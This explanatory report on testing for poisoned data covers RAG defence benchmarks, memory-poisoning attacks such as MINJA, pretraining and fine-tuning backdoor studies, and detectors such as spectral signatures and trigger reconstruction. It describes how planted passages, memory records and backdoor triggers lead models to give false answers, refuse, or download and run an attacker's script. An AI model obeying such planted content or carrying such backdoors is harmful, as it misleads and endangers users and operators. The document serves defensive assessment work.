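Researchers usually test their own defences under their own conditions, so a common benchmark is useful. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. For each category of attack, they used 100 target questions, chosen so that the system didn't already give the attacker's answer before the attack. The system used Contriever as the embedding model, retrieved five passages per question, and used GPT-4o-mini as the language model. They ran each test five times and averaged the results.

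These are some of the attack success rates on Natural Questions:

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | InstructRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 62% | 60% | 57% | 31% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 89% | 90% | 53% | 25% | 3% |
| Planted instructions to give a false answer | 94% | 94% | 41% | 28% | 3% |
| Planted instructions to refuse | 85% | 85% | 7% | 53% | 1% |

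InstructRAG has the model explain which passages it trusts before it answers. RobustRAG gets an answer from each passage separately and combines the answers. InstructRAG did much better against the planted refusals than against false answers. RobustRAG did worst against the planted refusals, although it cut the success rates of two other attacks that make the system refuse chosen questions to 11% each. Because results vary this much between attacks, a company should test against the attacks that would hurt it most.

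TrustRAG looks by far the best, but the 3% result for CorruptRAG doesn't show that it would stop a CorruptRAG passage planted alone. The benchmark's retrieval F1-score for CorruptRAG was 0.86. This score combines the planted share of the retrieved passages with the retrieved share of the planted ones. With one planted passage among five retrieved, those shares are at most 0.2 and 1, so the score is at most 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2, or 0.33. The researchers must therefore have planted several CorruptRAG passages per question, which makes them easier to cluster.

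A lower attack success rate also doesn't mean the other answers were right. Against black-box PoisonedRAG, the system with TrustRAG gave the attacker's answer 5% of the time and the correct answer 68% of the time. The remaining 27% of answers were neither.

Most questions originally retrieved only one passage with the correct answer. Adding more genuine passages with the correct answer to the corpus, in two steps, cut black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. The success rate of CorruptRAG's second version fell more slowly, from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. A company that states a rule on only one page is closer to the original conditions, under which both attacks succeeded more often.

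Black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate ranged from 54% to 76% across the ten language models that the researchers tried. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are less useful today.

### Wrong answers that a defence introduces

Two papers from October 2026 argue that the usual ways of scoring defences are misleading. Dahal and Xiong object that an attack success rate can hide harm the defence itself causes. They ask each question with and without planted passages, and run both cases with the defence off and on.

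They tested three defences with Llama-3-8B, a small open model. KeywordAgg is their adaptation of RobustRAG, and the cautious prompt is an instruction to the model to be careful about unreliable evidence. The table shows how many HotpotQA answers out of 100 contained the attacker's answer before and after they turned on each defence.

| Defence | Clean corpus | One planted passage per question | Five planted passages per question |
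|---|---|---|---|
| KeywordAgg | 17 → 7 | 60 → 60 | 96 → 91 |
| Cautious prompt | 17 → 4 | 60 → 72 | 96 → 94 |
| TrustRAG | 17 → 29 | 60 → 60 | 96 → 32 |

With one planted passage, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it in 20 others, so the total number of responses containing it did not change. Counting only the removals would make it look as if TrustRAG had stopped a third of the attacks (20 of 60).

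Subtracting the clean results from the poisoned ones doesn't solve this. Planting one passage per question added 60 − 17 = 43 cases of the attacker's answer without TrustRAG and 60 − 29 = 31 with it. The apparent improvement of 12 comes entirely from worse results on the clean corpus.

These counts are flawed too, because they include answers that mention the attacker's claim only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that had switched. TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 failures and cause 20 others. Sixteen of the preventions were genuine, but only six of the new failures were. In the other 14, the model had questioned or rejected the claim.

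The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, TrustRAG reduced endorsements from 35 to 11, while the cautious prompt increased them from 35 to 61. On Natural Questions, KeywordAgg did slightly better than TrustRAG when software searched for the words (42 against 46), but much worse when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers (20 against 7). In a check of 100 answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 64 of the 69 endorsement decisions where it gave a definite yes or no, but it gave no definite answer on another 26.

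For the heat pump company, searching the answers for "Q7714" is therefore only a first pass. Somebody should read every answer that contains the number and also check whether the other answers are correct, since a defence can prevent the false answer by making the system's answers vague. Dahal and Xiong couldn't determine whether TrustRAG does this, because the judge was unsure about 147 of 200 answers to ordinary HotpotQA questions.

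They also tested detectors that look at the spread of the search scores. One detector used a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean cases. With one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA cases in which the answer contained the attacker's claim. With five planted passages, it caught none of the 96 such cases. One planted passage scores much higher than its neighbours, but five leave no ordinary scores for comparison. An assessor should therefore vary the number of planted passages, because a filter that stops one may miss five. TrustRAG shows that a filter can also stop five but miss one.

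Each test used only 100 questions, and the defences were adaptations, so the exact rankings may not hold elsewhere. For example, TrustRAG's net change of zero on HotpotQA has a 95% interval from 12 points worse to 13 points better. It is also worth saving complete answers. An early version of the researchers' software saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's answers, so KeywordAgg's count with one planted passage appeared to be 23 instead of 60 until they corrected the mistake.

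### Detectors that rank well and still miss everything

Kumar and Sahaym's objection concerns detectors that give each passage a suspicion score. Researchers often report how well such a detector ranks passages, but a running system needs a threshold to decide which ones to block.

Their clearest example is a GPT-2 perplexity filter tested on Natural Questions with PoisonedRAG's original planted passages. Its AUC was 0.773, so a planted passage scored higher than a clean one about 77% of the time. They set the threshold so that 99% of clean passages in a separate sample scored below it. At that threshold, the filter flagged 0.5% of clean passages and missed every planted one. When they allowed it to flag 5% of clean passages, it still missed 80.9% of the planted ones.

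As a simplified example, suppose 100 clean passages have scores from 1 to 100, and the planted passages all score 77.5. Each planted passage scores higher than 77 of the clean ones, so the AUC is 0.77. But a threshold of 99 catches none of the planted passages. Lowering it to 77 catches them all but flags 23 of the clean passages, which is far too many for most companies.

On medical documents, the same filter missed only 6.2% of planted passages and had an AUC of 0.993. The researchers had generated those passages from a template, which made them easier to spot, so the result depends as much on how the passages were written as on the filter.

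Other detectors relied on different incidental features of the test data. Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the copied question from the start of PoisonedRAG's passages. The search still returned 93% of the passages for their questions, but the miss rate of RAGuard, a filter that checks perplexity and similarity to the question, rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Among the medical documents, planted passages were shorter than clean ones. Padding them to normal length with shuffled words raised the miss rate of TrustRAG's clustering stage from 0% to 82.7%.

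The researchers' own detector missed 98.6% of the padded passages at its working threshold, although its AUC was still 0.953. Resetting the threshold to flag 5% of clean passages would have reduced the misses to 32.1%. When they also removed the copied question and padded the passages with genuine text, the AUC fell to about 0.5, so no threshold could have helped. But the search then returned only 18% of the planted passages, which made the attack much weaker.

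A review of 21 published evaluations of defences found that at least eight used poisoned passages containing the exact target question, and five used passages that stood out by their length or repeated text. Twelve didn't report a false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice.

The study is small, with 40 test questions for each set of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. The researchers used their own versions of seven of the defences. They based the perplexity threshold on at most 200 clean passages, so it depended on the one or two highest scores. Their method for predicting which tests will be too easy was wrong for 40 of 90 combinations of documents, attack and defence. Despite these limitations, the perplexity example is enough to show the basic point about thresholds.

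An assessor can write each planted document in two versions, one that opens with the target question and one that doesn't, both about as long as the genuine documents. The results should include the false positive and false negative rates at the threshold the company uses. For every planted document that a filter missed, the assessor should also check that the search returned it, because a document that isn't retrieved shouldn't count as having evaded the filter.

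### Memory that changes answers later

An assistant with long-term memory can store a false statement from a document and repeat it weeks later, after the document is gone. Testers who ask their questions only right after planting the document would miss this.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, runs a series of sessions in order. It describes the memory with two equations:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

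Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before session t, the assistant uses the user's request xₜ to retrieve relevant memories cₜ from Mₜ₋₁, the memory left by the previous session. After the session, it updates the memory using τₜ, the full record of the session. The attacker can change only what the assistant reads through a tool, such as a web page. If the attacker's false text becomes part of τₜ, the assistant may save it and retrieve it in later sessions.

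The assessor can extend the planted-document test in the same way. The assistant reads the false form number in the first session, handles ordinary requests for the next 20, and then gets the target question. The invented results below are for 50 such series:

| Stage | Series remaining | Where to look for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant saves the false form number | 40 | Rules on what it may save, and from which sources |
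| Number is still in memory after 20 sessions | 32 | Expiry dates and regular review of memories |
| Assistant retrieves it for the target question | 24 | Memory search, and separation between users |
| Answer changes | 12 | How the model weighs a memory against a document |

The overall rate is 12 of 50, or 24%. To see how the effect changes over time, the assessor should also test after one session and after five, but on separate copies, because asking the target question can create a new memory that would affect any later result on the same copy. Each test needs a matching series without the false document. At the end, it's safer to restore the memory from a snapshot than to delete the false note, because the assistant may have merged the note into others.

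The test settings should match those of the live system. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that assistants designed to save and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection didn't cover memory poisoning.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, the best-known attack on memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who only sends queries and plants no document. The queries contain extra text that leads the assistant to write false reasoning steps, which it stores as a record of a completed task. The attacker then repeats the query with less and less of the extra text, until the stored record looks normal. When another user asks something similar, the assistant retrieves the record and follows the same reasoning.

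According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, MINJA got its records into memory more than 95% of the time and succeeded in more than 70% of attacks, on models including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures may be too high for a system in regular use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that earlier tests started with very little in memory, used few attack queries and kept the retrieval settings fixed. A live assistant has many genuine records that compete with the false ones. This is a good reason to start the test from a copy of the real memory instead of an empty one, but the attack might still succeed.

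MINJA also depends on users sharing a memory. Users of the heat pump company's assistant share its notes on common faults, so the assessor should plant the false record from one test account and ask the target question from another. If the record never reaches the second account, the company has closed this route, whatever the attack's success rates are elsewhere.

Some of these attacks are hard to notice while they are under way. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a University of Calgary study that tested four kinds of attack in 2,614 simulated series of steps by assistants with memory. Two of them, slow drift and backdoor triggers, could pass checks that looked at one step at a time, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. The finding supports comparing whole series with and without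 the false document, since each answer in a slow drift may differ only slightly from the one before.

A clean result covers only the number of sessions tested. If the assistant deletes or downgrades memories by date, the assessor should also move the copy's clock forward between sessions, because running 20 sessions in an afternoon doesn't show the effect of a month passing.

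## Searching training data for poisoned examples

The best time to search training data for poisoned examples is before training, because deleting an example later does not remove what the model learned from it. The difficulty of the search depends largely on how few poisoned examples an attacker needs.

### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and their training sets had between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever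 the trigger appeared.

The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so the extra clean data didn't weaken the attack. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, but 420,000 were enough.

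The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and their behaviours as low-stakes. The largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones, and the researchers didn't check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive later training to turn the model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set. A filter would probably have caught many of them, since pages that end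 in hundreds of random tokens are easy to recognise.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex and more harmful behaviour, in which the backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. In one test, the trigger was a type of file path that a user might mention anyway. When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the largest agent ran the script at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%.

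The researchers also tried smaller amounts of poison, but only with the rare string and with one training run for each amount. The attack succeeded for 20.0% of requests in the matching run with 0.1% of tokens poisoned, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The 0.0005% run used 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, although the number of poisoned tokens was similar. Making a model take a harmful action therefore seems to require much more poison than making it produce gibberish. The experiment can't show whether the required number stays constant as training sets grow, because every model was trained on the same amount of data.

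For some attacks, the percentage of poisoned examples does matter. The covert fine-tuning poison in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. Other attacks need fewer than 250 examples. Souly and colleagues cite one from 2023 that needed only 100 during fine-tuning. An assessor therefore can't dismiss a group of 60 suspicious examples because it is smaller than 250.

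There is also some evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and that this text later let users bypass the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than an independent investigation.

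### What a 99.9% filter achieves

If a filter removes a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who wants 250 to remain has to insert 250 / (1 − r).

| Share of poison the filter removes | Documents the attacker must insert |
|---|---|
| 0% | 250 |
| 6% | 266 |
| 60% | 625 |
| 90% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 |

At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured for planted comments, an attacker would need about 6,300 successful posts to get 250 comments through ordinary web cleaning. Adding a filter that removes 99.9% of the remaining planted comments would raise that to 6.3 million posts.

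Banerjee and Aarne are more pessimistic. They start from 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker must insert 287.5 million tokens for that many to get through. That is only 0.00029% of the training data for the model they assume, which has 5 trillion weights and is trained on 100 trillion tokens. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poison to compromise a model.

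Their assumption about document length matters little. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, which raises the share to 0.00042%. The size of the imagined model matters more. It is nearly 400 times as large as the largest model in the experiments, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that size. The percentage is also a poor measure of the attacker's work, because the attacker has to write and place 250,000 documents however large the rest of the corpus is.

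Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that they assume no false positives. Suppose the 100 trillion tokens are 100 billion documents and the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of them. It would then flag 100 million clean documents along with the 249,750 poisoned ones, so only about one in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned. Nobody could review all of these, but a developer could delete them all and lose only 0.1% of the data. This would do much less harm than deleting a company's only manual for a heat pump, unless the filter removed most of the text on a particular subject.

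The most doubtful assumption is that every poisoned document has the same 99.9% chance of removal. An attacker's documents usually follow one design, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss many of the others. A filter could average 99.9% by catching 999 designs and missing one, and an attacker who found that design would need only 250 documents. Draganov and colleagues found that the rate can vary widely, with their filters catching every example of an obvious backdoor but less than 6% of the covert poison. Banerjee and Aarne themselves recommend keeping filters secret so that attackers can't test their documents against them.

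Hu and colleagues also say that filters must catch almost all the poison (near-perfect recall), but their results suggest that a weaker filter could help against the backdoor they tested. Removing 90% of the poison from a training set that is 0.1% poison would leave about 0.01%. At that level, the rare-string attack succeeded for only 0.8% of requests. They didn't test the more effective file-path trigger at that level.

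### Repeated text and suspicious phrases

Near-duplicate search finds documents that share most of their wording. Software breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, turns these into a small numerical fingerprint, and compares only documents whose fingerprints partly match, so the search works even on very large corpora. Many developers already use it to remove repeated web pages. It finds the copies when an attacker posts the same page a thousand times with small changes.

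Searching for similar documents would probably find little of the poison in these two experiments. Souly and colleagues' documents had different openings and gibberish, so the trigger was the only text they shared. Hu and colleagues had a language model write documents on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, such as forum answers and change logs. Many stated the link between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose. These documents worked better than imitated conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger. The conversations succeeded for only 3.2% of requests with the file-path trigger.

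Another approach is to look for phrases that nearly always occur with the same outcome. For the heat pump company's small sorting model, the outcome is the label, "urgent" or "routine". Suppose half of its 5,000 fine-tuning tickets have each label. The phrase "blue folder" appears in 40 tickets, and 38 of these are labelled routine. If the phrase had nothing to do with the label, each ticket would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 38 or more routine labels would be

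P(X ≥ 38) = [C(40,38) + C(40,39) + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ = (780 + 40 + 1) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here C(40,38) is the number of ways to choose 38 tickets out of 40. The result is about 7.5 in ten billion. An assessor who tests many phrases will find some strange ones by chance, so the assessor has to multiply this probability by the number of tests. For a million phrases, the product is 0.00075, or 0.0015 if the assessor looks for an excess of either label, so chance is still a very poor explanation.

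But suppose the company gives every customer a blue folder containing the warranty papers. Customers who mention the folder are mostly asking about paperwork, so staff correctly marked 38 of the 40 tickets as routine. The other two came from people whose heating had failed and who had looked in the folder for a phone number. These numbers are the same as they would be for a planted trigger, so the calculation shows that the phrase and the label are connected, but not why.

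Most of the phrases at the top of such a list will have an innocent explanation. The model is supposed to learn, for example, that "no heating" goes with "urgent". The reviewer should therefore start with phrases that have no obvious connection to the label, then read the tickets that contain them. If several of the 38 describe refrigerant leaks, somebody has either made serious mistakes or changed the labels on purpose. Correct labels don't rule out poisoning, because an attacker can add the phrase to tickets that really are routine. Provenance is more useful in that case, since 38 tickets from four new email addresses in one week are much more suspicious than 38 from long-standing customers over three years.

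An innocent pattern can still cause harm. The model may learn that "blue folder" means routine and then misfile a ticket that mentions the folder but reports a leak. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a phishing detector that relies too much on corporate jargon as a sign that an email is legitimate. The company could fix its ticket model by adding to the training data urgent tickets that mention the folder.

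The test also misses rare triggers. If every ticket containing a phrase has the same label, and half of all tickets have that label, the phrase must occur in at least 25 tickets to be significant at the 5% level after correction for a million tests. If only a tenth of all tickets have the label, eight are enough. A chat model's training data has no such labels, but the assessor can instead define outcomes such as a refusal, a link to a particular domain or a recommendation of a particular product.

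### Outliers inside a model

A trained model turns each input into lists of numbers at several stages of its calculation. These internal representations can separate poisoned examples from clean ones even when the original inputs look alike. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use them in the following way:

1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the representation R(xᵢ) of each.
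3. Calculate the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each one.
4. Find v, the direction in which the results vary most, and give each example an outlier score:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, repeat this for the other labels, and train a new model on the rest.

Suppose each ticket's representation has only two numbers and v is (1, 0). If subtracting the average leaves (1, 2) for one ticket and (8, 1) for another, their scores are 1² = 1 and 8² = 64. Poisoned tickets should have high scores because the trigger strongly affects the model's decision and is therefore prominent in its representations.

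The user has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, and the method removes one and a half times that many for each label. If the heat pump company guesses 50, the method will remove 75 routine tickets even if all of them are clean, so the removals are not evidence that the set contained poison.

The method comes with a mathematical guarantee if the poisoned and clean examples are far enough apart:

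‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The two μs are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the data. The condition gets harder to meet as poisoned examples get rarer. With 50 poisoned tickets among 2,500, the averages have to be about 17σ apart, and with five, about 55σ. The method can still work when the condition isn't met, but the guarantee no longer applies.

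The original experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 per label. With 250 poisoned images in the training data, the model misclassified more than 90% of the images that contained the trigger. After the removal and retraining, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of a clean model's. But the experiments tested only small image classifiers, and the poison was 5% of a label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) later tested the method on poisoned images that were much harder for the model to distinguish from clean ones. In most of the tests, the method found none of the poisoned images, even though the researchers specified which label to examine.

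*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a related method, which takes the representations from the model's last hidden layer, just before the output, and reduces them to fewer numbers. The k-means clustering algorithm then splits the examples with each label into two groups. If one group is poisoned, the two should be clearly separate, because the model should have reached the same label for different reasons. The researchers tested the method on film reviews as well as images.

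*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two groups whether or not anything is poisoned. The heat pump company's routine tickets might split into invoices and appointments. Scoring how well the groups separate doesn't always distinguish poisoned data from clean data. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets of images scored higher than sets that contained backdoor images.

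Draganov and colleagues tested both methods on language-model fine-tuning data. After they filtered the data with spectral signatures, their covert attack on GPT-4.1 Mini succeeded 36% to 78% of the time, depending on the target. The range was the same when they instead removed a random 10% of the examples. Activation clustering lowered the success rate only to between 30% and 64%. However, they took the representations from a separate sentence-embedding model rather than the model trained on the poisoned data. The spectral signatures method relies on training to make the trigger stand out, so this was not a full test of it.

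Researchers still use spectral signatures on other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies them to models that process source code. Both methods are worth trying on the small sorting model because the company has the model's weights and labelled tickets. They are harder to apply to a chat model, whose answers don't fall into a few labelled groups.

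### Tracing a bad answer to its examples

If a model has already given a harmful answer, an assessor can try to find the training examples that made it more likely. Influence functions estimate how the answer would change if the developer retrained the model without a particular example. In simplified form, the score for example i is

influence(i) = g_bad · (H⁻¹ gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the example's gradient, a list of how a small change to each weight would change the model's error on that example, and g_bad is the same list for the harmful answer. H describes how the training error curves around the model's final weights, and H⁻¹ corrects for that curvature. A high score means that learning from the example probably made the harmful answer more likely. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers use approximations.

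*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests a related method that uses gradients of the model's internal representations. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 clean ones, then started the search from a prompt that produced a harmful answer. The paper reports nearly 100% precision, meaning that almost every example the method flagged was harmful.

These were favourable conditions. One example in 20 was openly harmful, so a simpler filter might have found many of them too. The researchers also started with a bad answer to trace. With a backdoor, the assessor normally sees the bad answer only after finding the trigger, or after the attacker has used it.

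*Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on models whose training data the researchers controlled. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property the researchers were looking for. If the small model wrongly marks a leak as routine, for example, the top-scoring tickets might contain a planted phrase, or they might just be short tickets from the same town.

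A high score also doesn't prove that removing the example would fix the problem. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing examples or changing their weight in training. The heat pump company can check this because retraining its small model takes little compute. It can retrain once without the 50 highest-scoring tickets and several times without 50 random ones. If the answer is corrected only when the highest-scoring tickets are removed, the company has much better evidence that those tickets caused the problem.

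Different attribution methods can also point to different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could choose the method that gives the result they want. The assessor should therefore choose the methods before seeing any results, and report the results from every method.

### Scores and reviews by language models

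Some filters score each example separately. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two of these on poisoned fine-tuning data. One flagged inputs with high perplexity, and the other flagged examples whose answers the model still predicted poorly after some training. With a false positive rate of at most 5%, the perplexity filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one test and none in another.

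The second filter had an AUC of 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on the other two. An AUC of 0 means that every poisoned example scored lower than every clean one, so a filter that flagged low scores would have separated them perfectly. The poisoned answers were unusually easy for the model to learn. An assessor should therefore check both the highest and lowest scores, although template replies will probably also score low, and an attacker who knows about the check could write examples that score in the middle.

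A language model can instead read each example and judge whether it looks suspicious. It can find problems that a word count would miss, such as the label "routine" on a ticket about a leak, but the prompt has to specify the right problem. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), a language model rated the quality of training examples, and three other detectors looked for unusual text. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, because the attackers had written ordinary, relevant questions and answers, which can deserve a high quality rating.

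Draganov and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.1-mini, to look specifically for poison. It caught every poisoned example when the backdoor used a conspicuous made-up trigger word, but wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. A simple word-frequency filter also caught all of them, with no false positives. The language model caught between 0.1% and 1.2% of the covert poison, depending on the target. It still caught at most 5.8% when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the target was. It had wrongly flagged 7.8% of examples in a clean dataset, so even the best of these results is hard to distinguish from false alarms.

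Some training examples can harm a model even though nothing in their content looks wrong. A dataset may therefore still be poisoned after people or a language model have reviewed it and found no problems.

The reviewing model also reads text that an attacker may have written. A ticket could contain instructions to approve the example, so the assessor should plant harmless tickets with such instructions and check whether the model follows them.

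### Five thousand tickets or 100 trillion tokens

The company can run all these methods on its fine-tuning set and have staff read every ticket. Far fewer checks are practical on a pretraining corpus. The last two rows below assume that a language model costs 10 cents per million tokens, that staff spend 30 seconds on each ticket, and that people read a pretraining corpus at 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year.

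| Method | 5,000 tickets | Corpus of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate search | Seconds | Affordable for a large developer |
| Phrases tied to one outcome | Minutes | Counting is affordable, but reviewing the innocent associations isn't |
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | One training run of the small model | A full training run first, and no labels to group the text by |
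| Attribution | Affordable | Roughly another pass over the data, so usually only for a selected part |
| Review by a language model | Less than a dollar | About $10 million |
| Reading by people | About 42 hours | About 2.8 million working years |

The heat pump company should probably start by having two people read the tickets independently, because this takes each of them only about a week. They can correct wrong labels at the same time, which improves the model even if nobody has poisoned the data. They should see who wrote and labelled each ticket. They should also read the tickets in the groups that the software flagged as suspicious, since a planted phrase is hard to notice when the 40 tickets containing it are scattered among 5,000.

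In a pretraining corpus, searching for specific harms is more realistic than searching for every kind of poison. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers who know which behaviour they fear, such as writing insecure code, may find the responsible text more easily. They list this as an open problem, so no reliable method exists yet. A developer could still select, for example, all the pages that mention both a command and a download address, and apply the more resource-intensive methods only to those. Any such selection would miss poison on subjects that nobody thought of.

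Developers can measure their filters by planting test examples, much as an assessor does with a retrieval corpus. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this to discover whether somebody has tampered with a filter. The examples should include ordinary prose as well as strange trigger words, and the developer should report the catch rate for each type, because an average would hide a type that the filter always misses. The heat pump company can request these rates from the developer of the large model it rents.

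## Testing a trained model for effects of poisoned data

An assessor has to test the model itself when nobody will supply its training data, when there is too much data to search for what may be only 250 poisoned documents, or when a search has found something suspicious and the company wants to know whether the model learned it. The first case applies to the large model the heat pump company rents, and the third may apply to its own sorting model.

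A downloaded model file can also contain ordinary malware that runs when someone loads it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate problem for malware scanners to handle. The assessor should scan the file for malware before running any of the tests below.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two open models to classify security alerts as benign or malicious. They trained one copy of each model on 1,000 correctly labelled alerts, and another on the same alerts plus 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all mislabelled as benign. They then measured each copy's overall accuracy and the share of Alice's malicious alerts it classified as benign.

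| Model | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama: Alice's alerts dismissed | Qwen3 4B: accuracy | Qwen: Alice's alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

The assessor needs to compare the original and poisoned models with a third model, fine-tuned in the same way on data without the suspicious examples. A company that looked only at accuracy would see the score more than quadruple and install the poisoned model. Comparing how the model handles Alice's alerts before and after fine-tuning isn't enough either, because fine-tuning on clean data raised the share of her malicious alerts that Qwen dismissed from 0% to 71%.

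The prompts should also come in matched pairs that differ in one detail, such as the same alert from Alice and from Bob. Karlsen and Eilertsen give no separate figure for malicious alerts from users other than Alice. About 85% of their original alerts were benign, so a model that called every alert benign would have scored about as well as their poisoned models. Those models may have learned to trust Alice or to call nearly every alert benign, and matched pairs would show which.

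Training models in the same way includes using the same training settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that compares models' weights instead of their answers. The test wrongly flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size eliminated these false alarms.

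### Why benchmark scores stay normal

Benchmark questions don't contain the trigger, so they don't set off a backdoor. An attacker can also train the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToxScreen*, where they built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. For most attacks, the training data contained the same kinds of request with and without the trigger, and the model learned to give the bad answer only when the trigger was present.

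The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of matching clean models. Accuracy on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%, with the direction depending on the attack. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts, but someone who downloads a model usually has no matching clean version to compare it with.

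### Reconstructing a trigger

A scanner can try to recover the trigger from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one that needs the model's files but no training data:

1. Give the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue writing. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings. Models often reproduce memorised text when prompted like this, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.
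2. Find the strings that recur in the output, and keep the largest group of similar ones.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each piece x in front of three ordinary questions and calculate the average of

L(x) = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

4. Put each of the ten lowest-scoring pieces in front of 24 other questions. Flag the model if any piece changes the answers enough.

L_attn measures how much attention flows from the question to the piece, L_ent measures how uncertain the model's next-word predictions are, and L_div measures how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. All three tend to be low when the piece contains the trigger, because the model's output then depends little on the question and shifts towards the attacker's. The Greek letters are weights the researchers chose.

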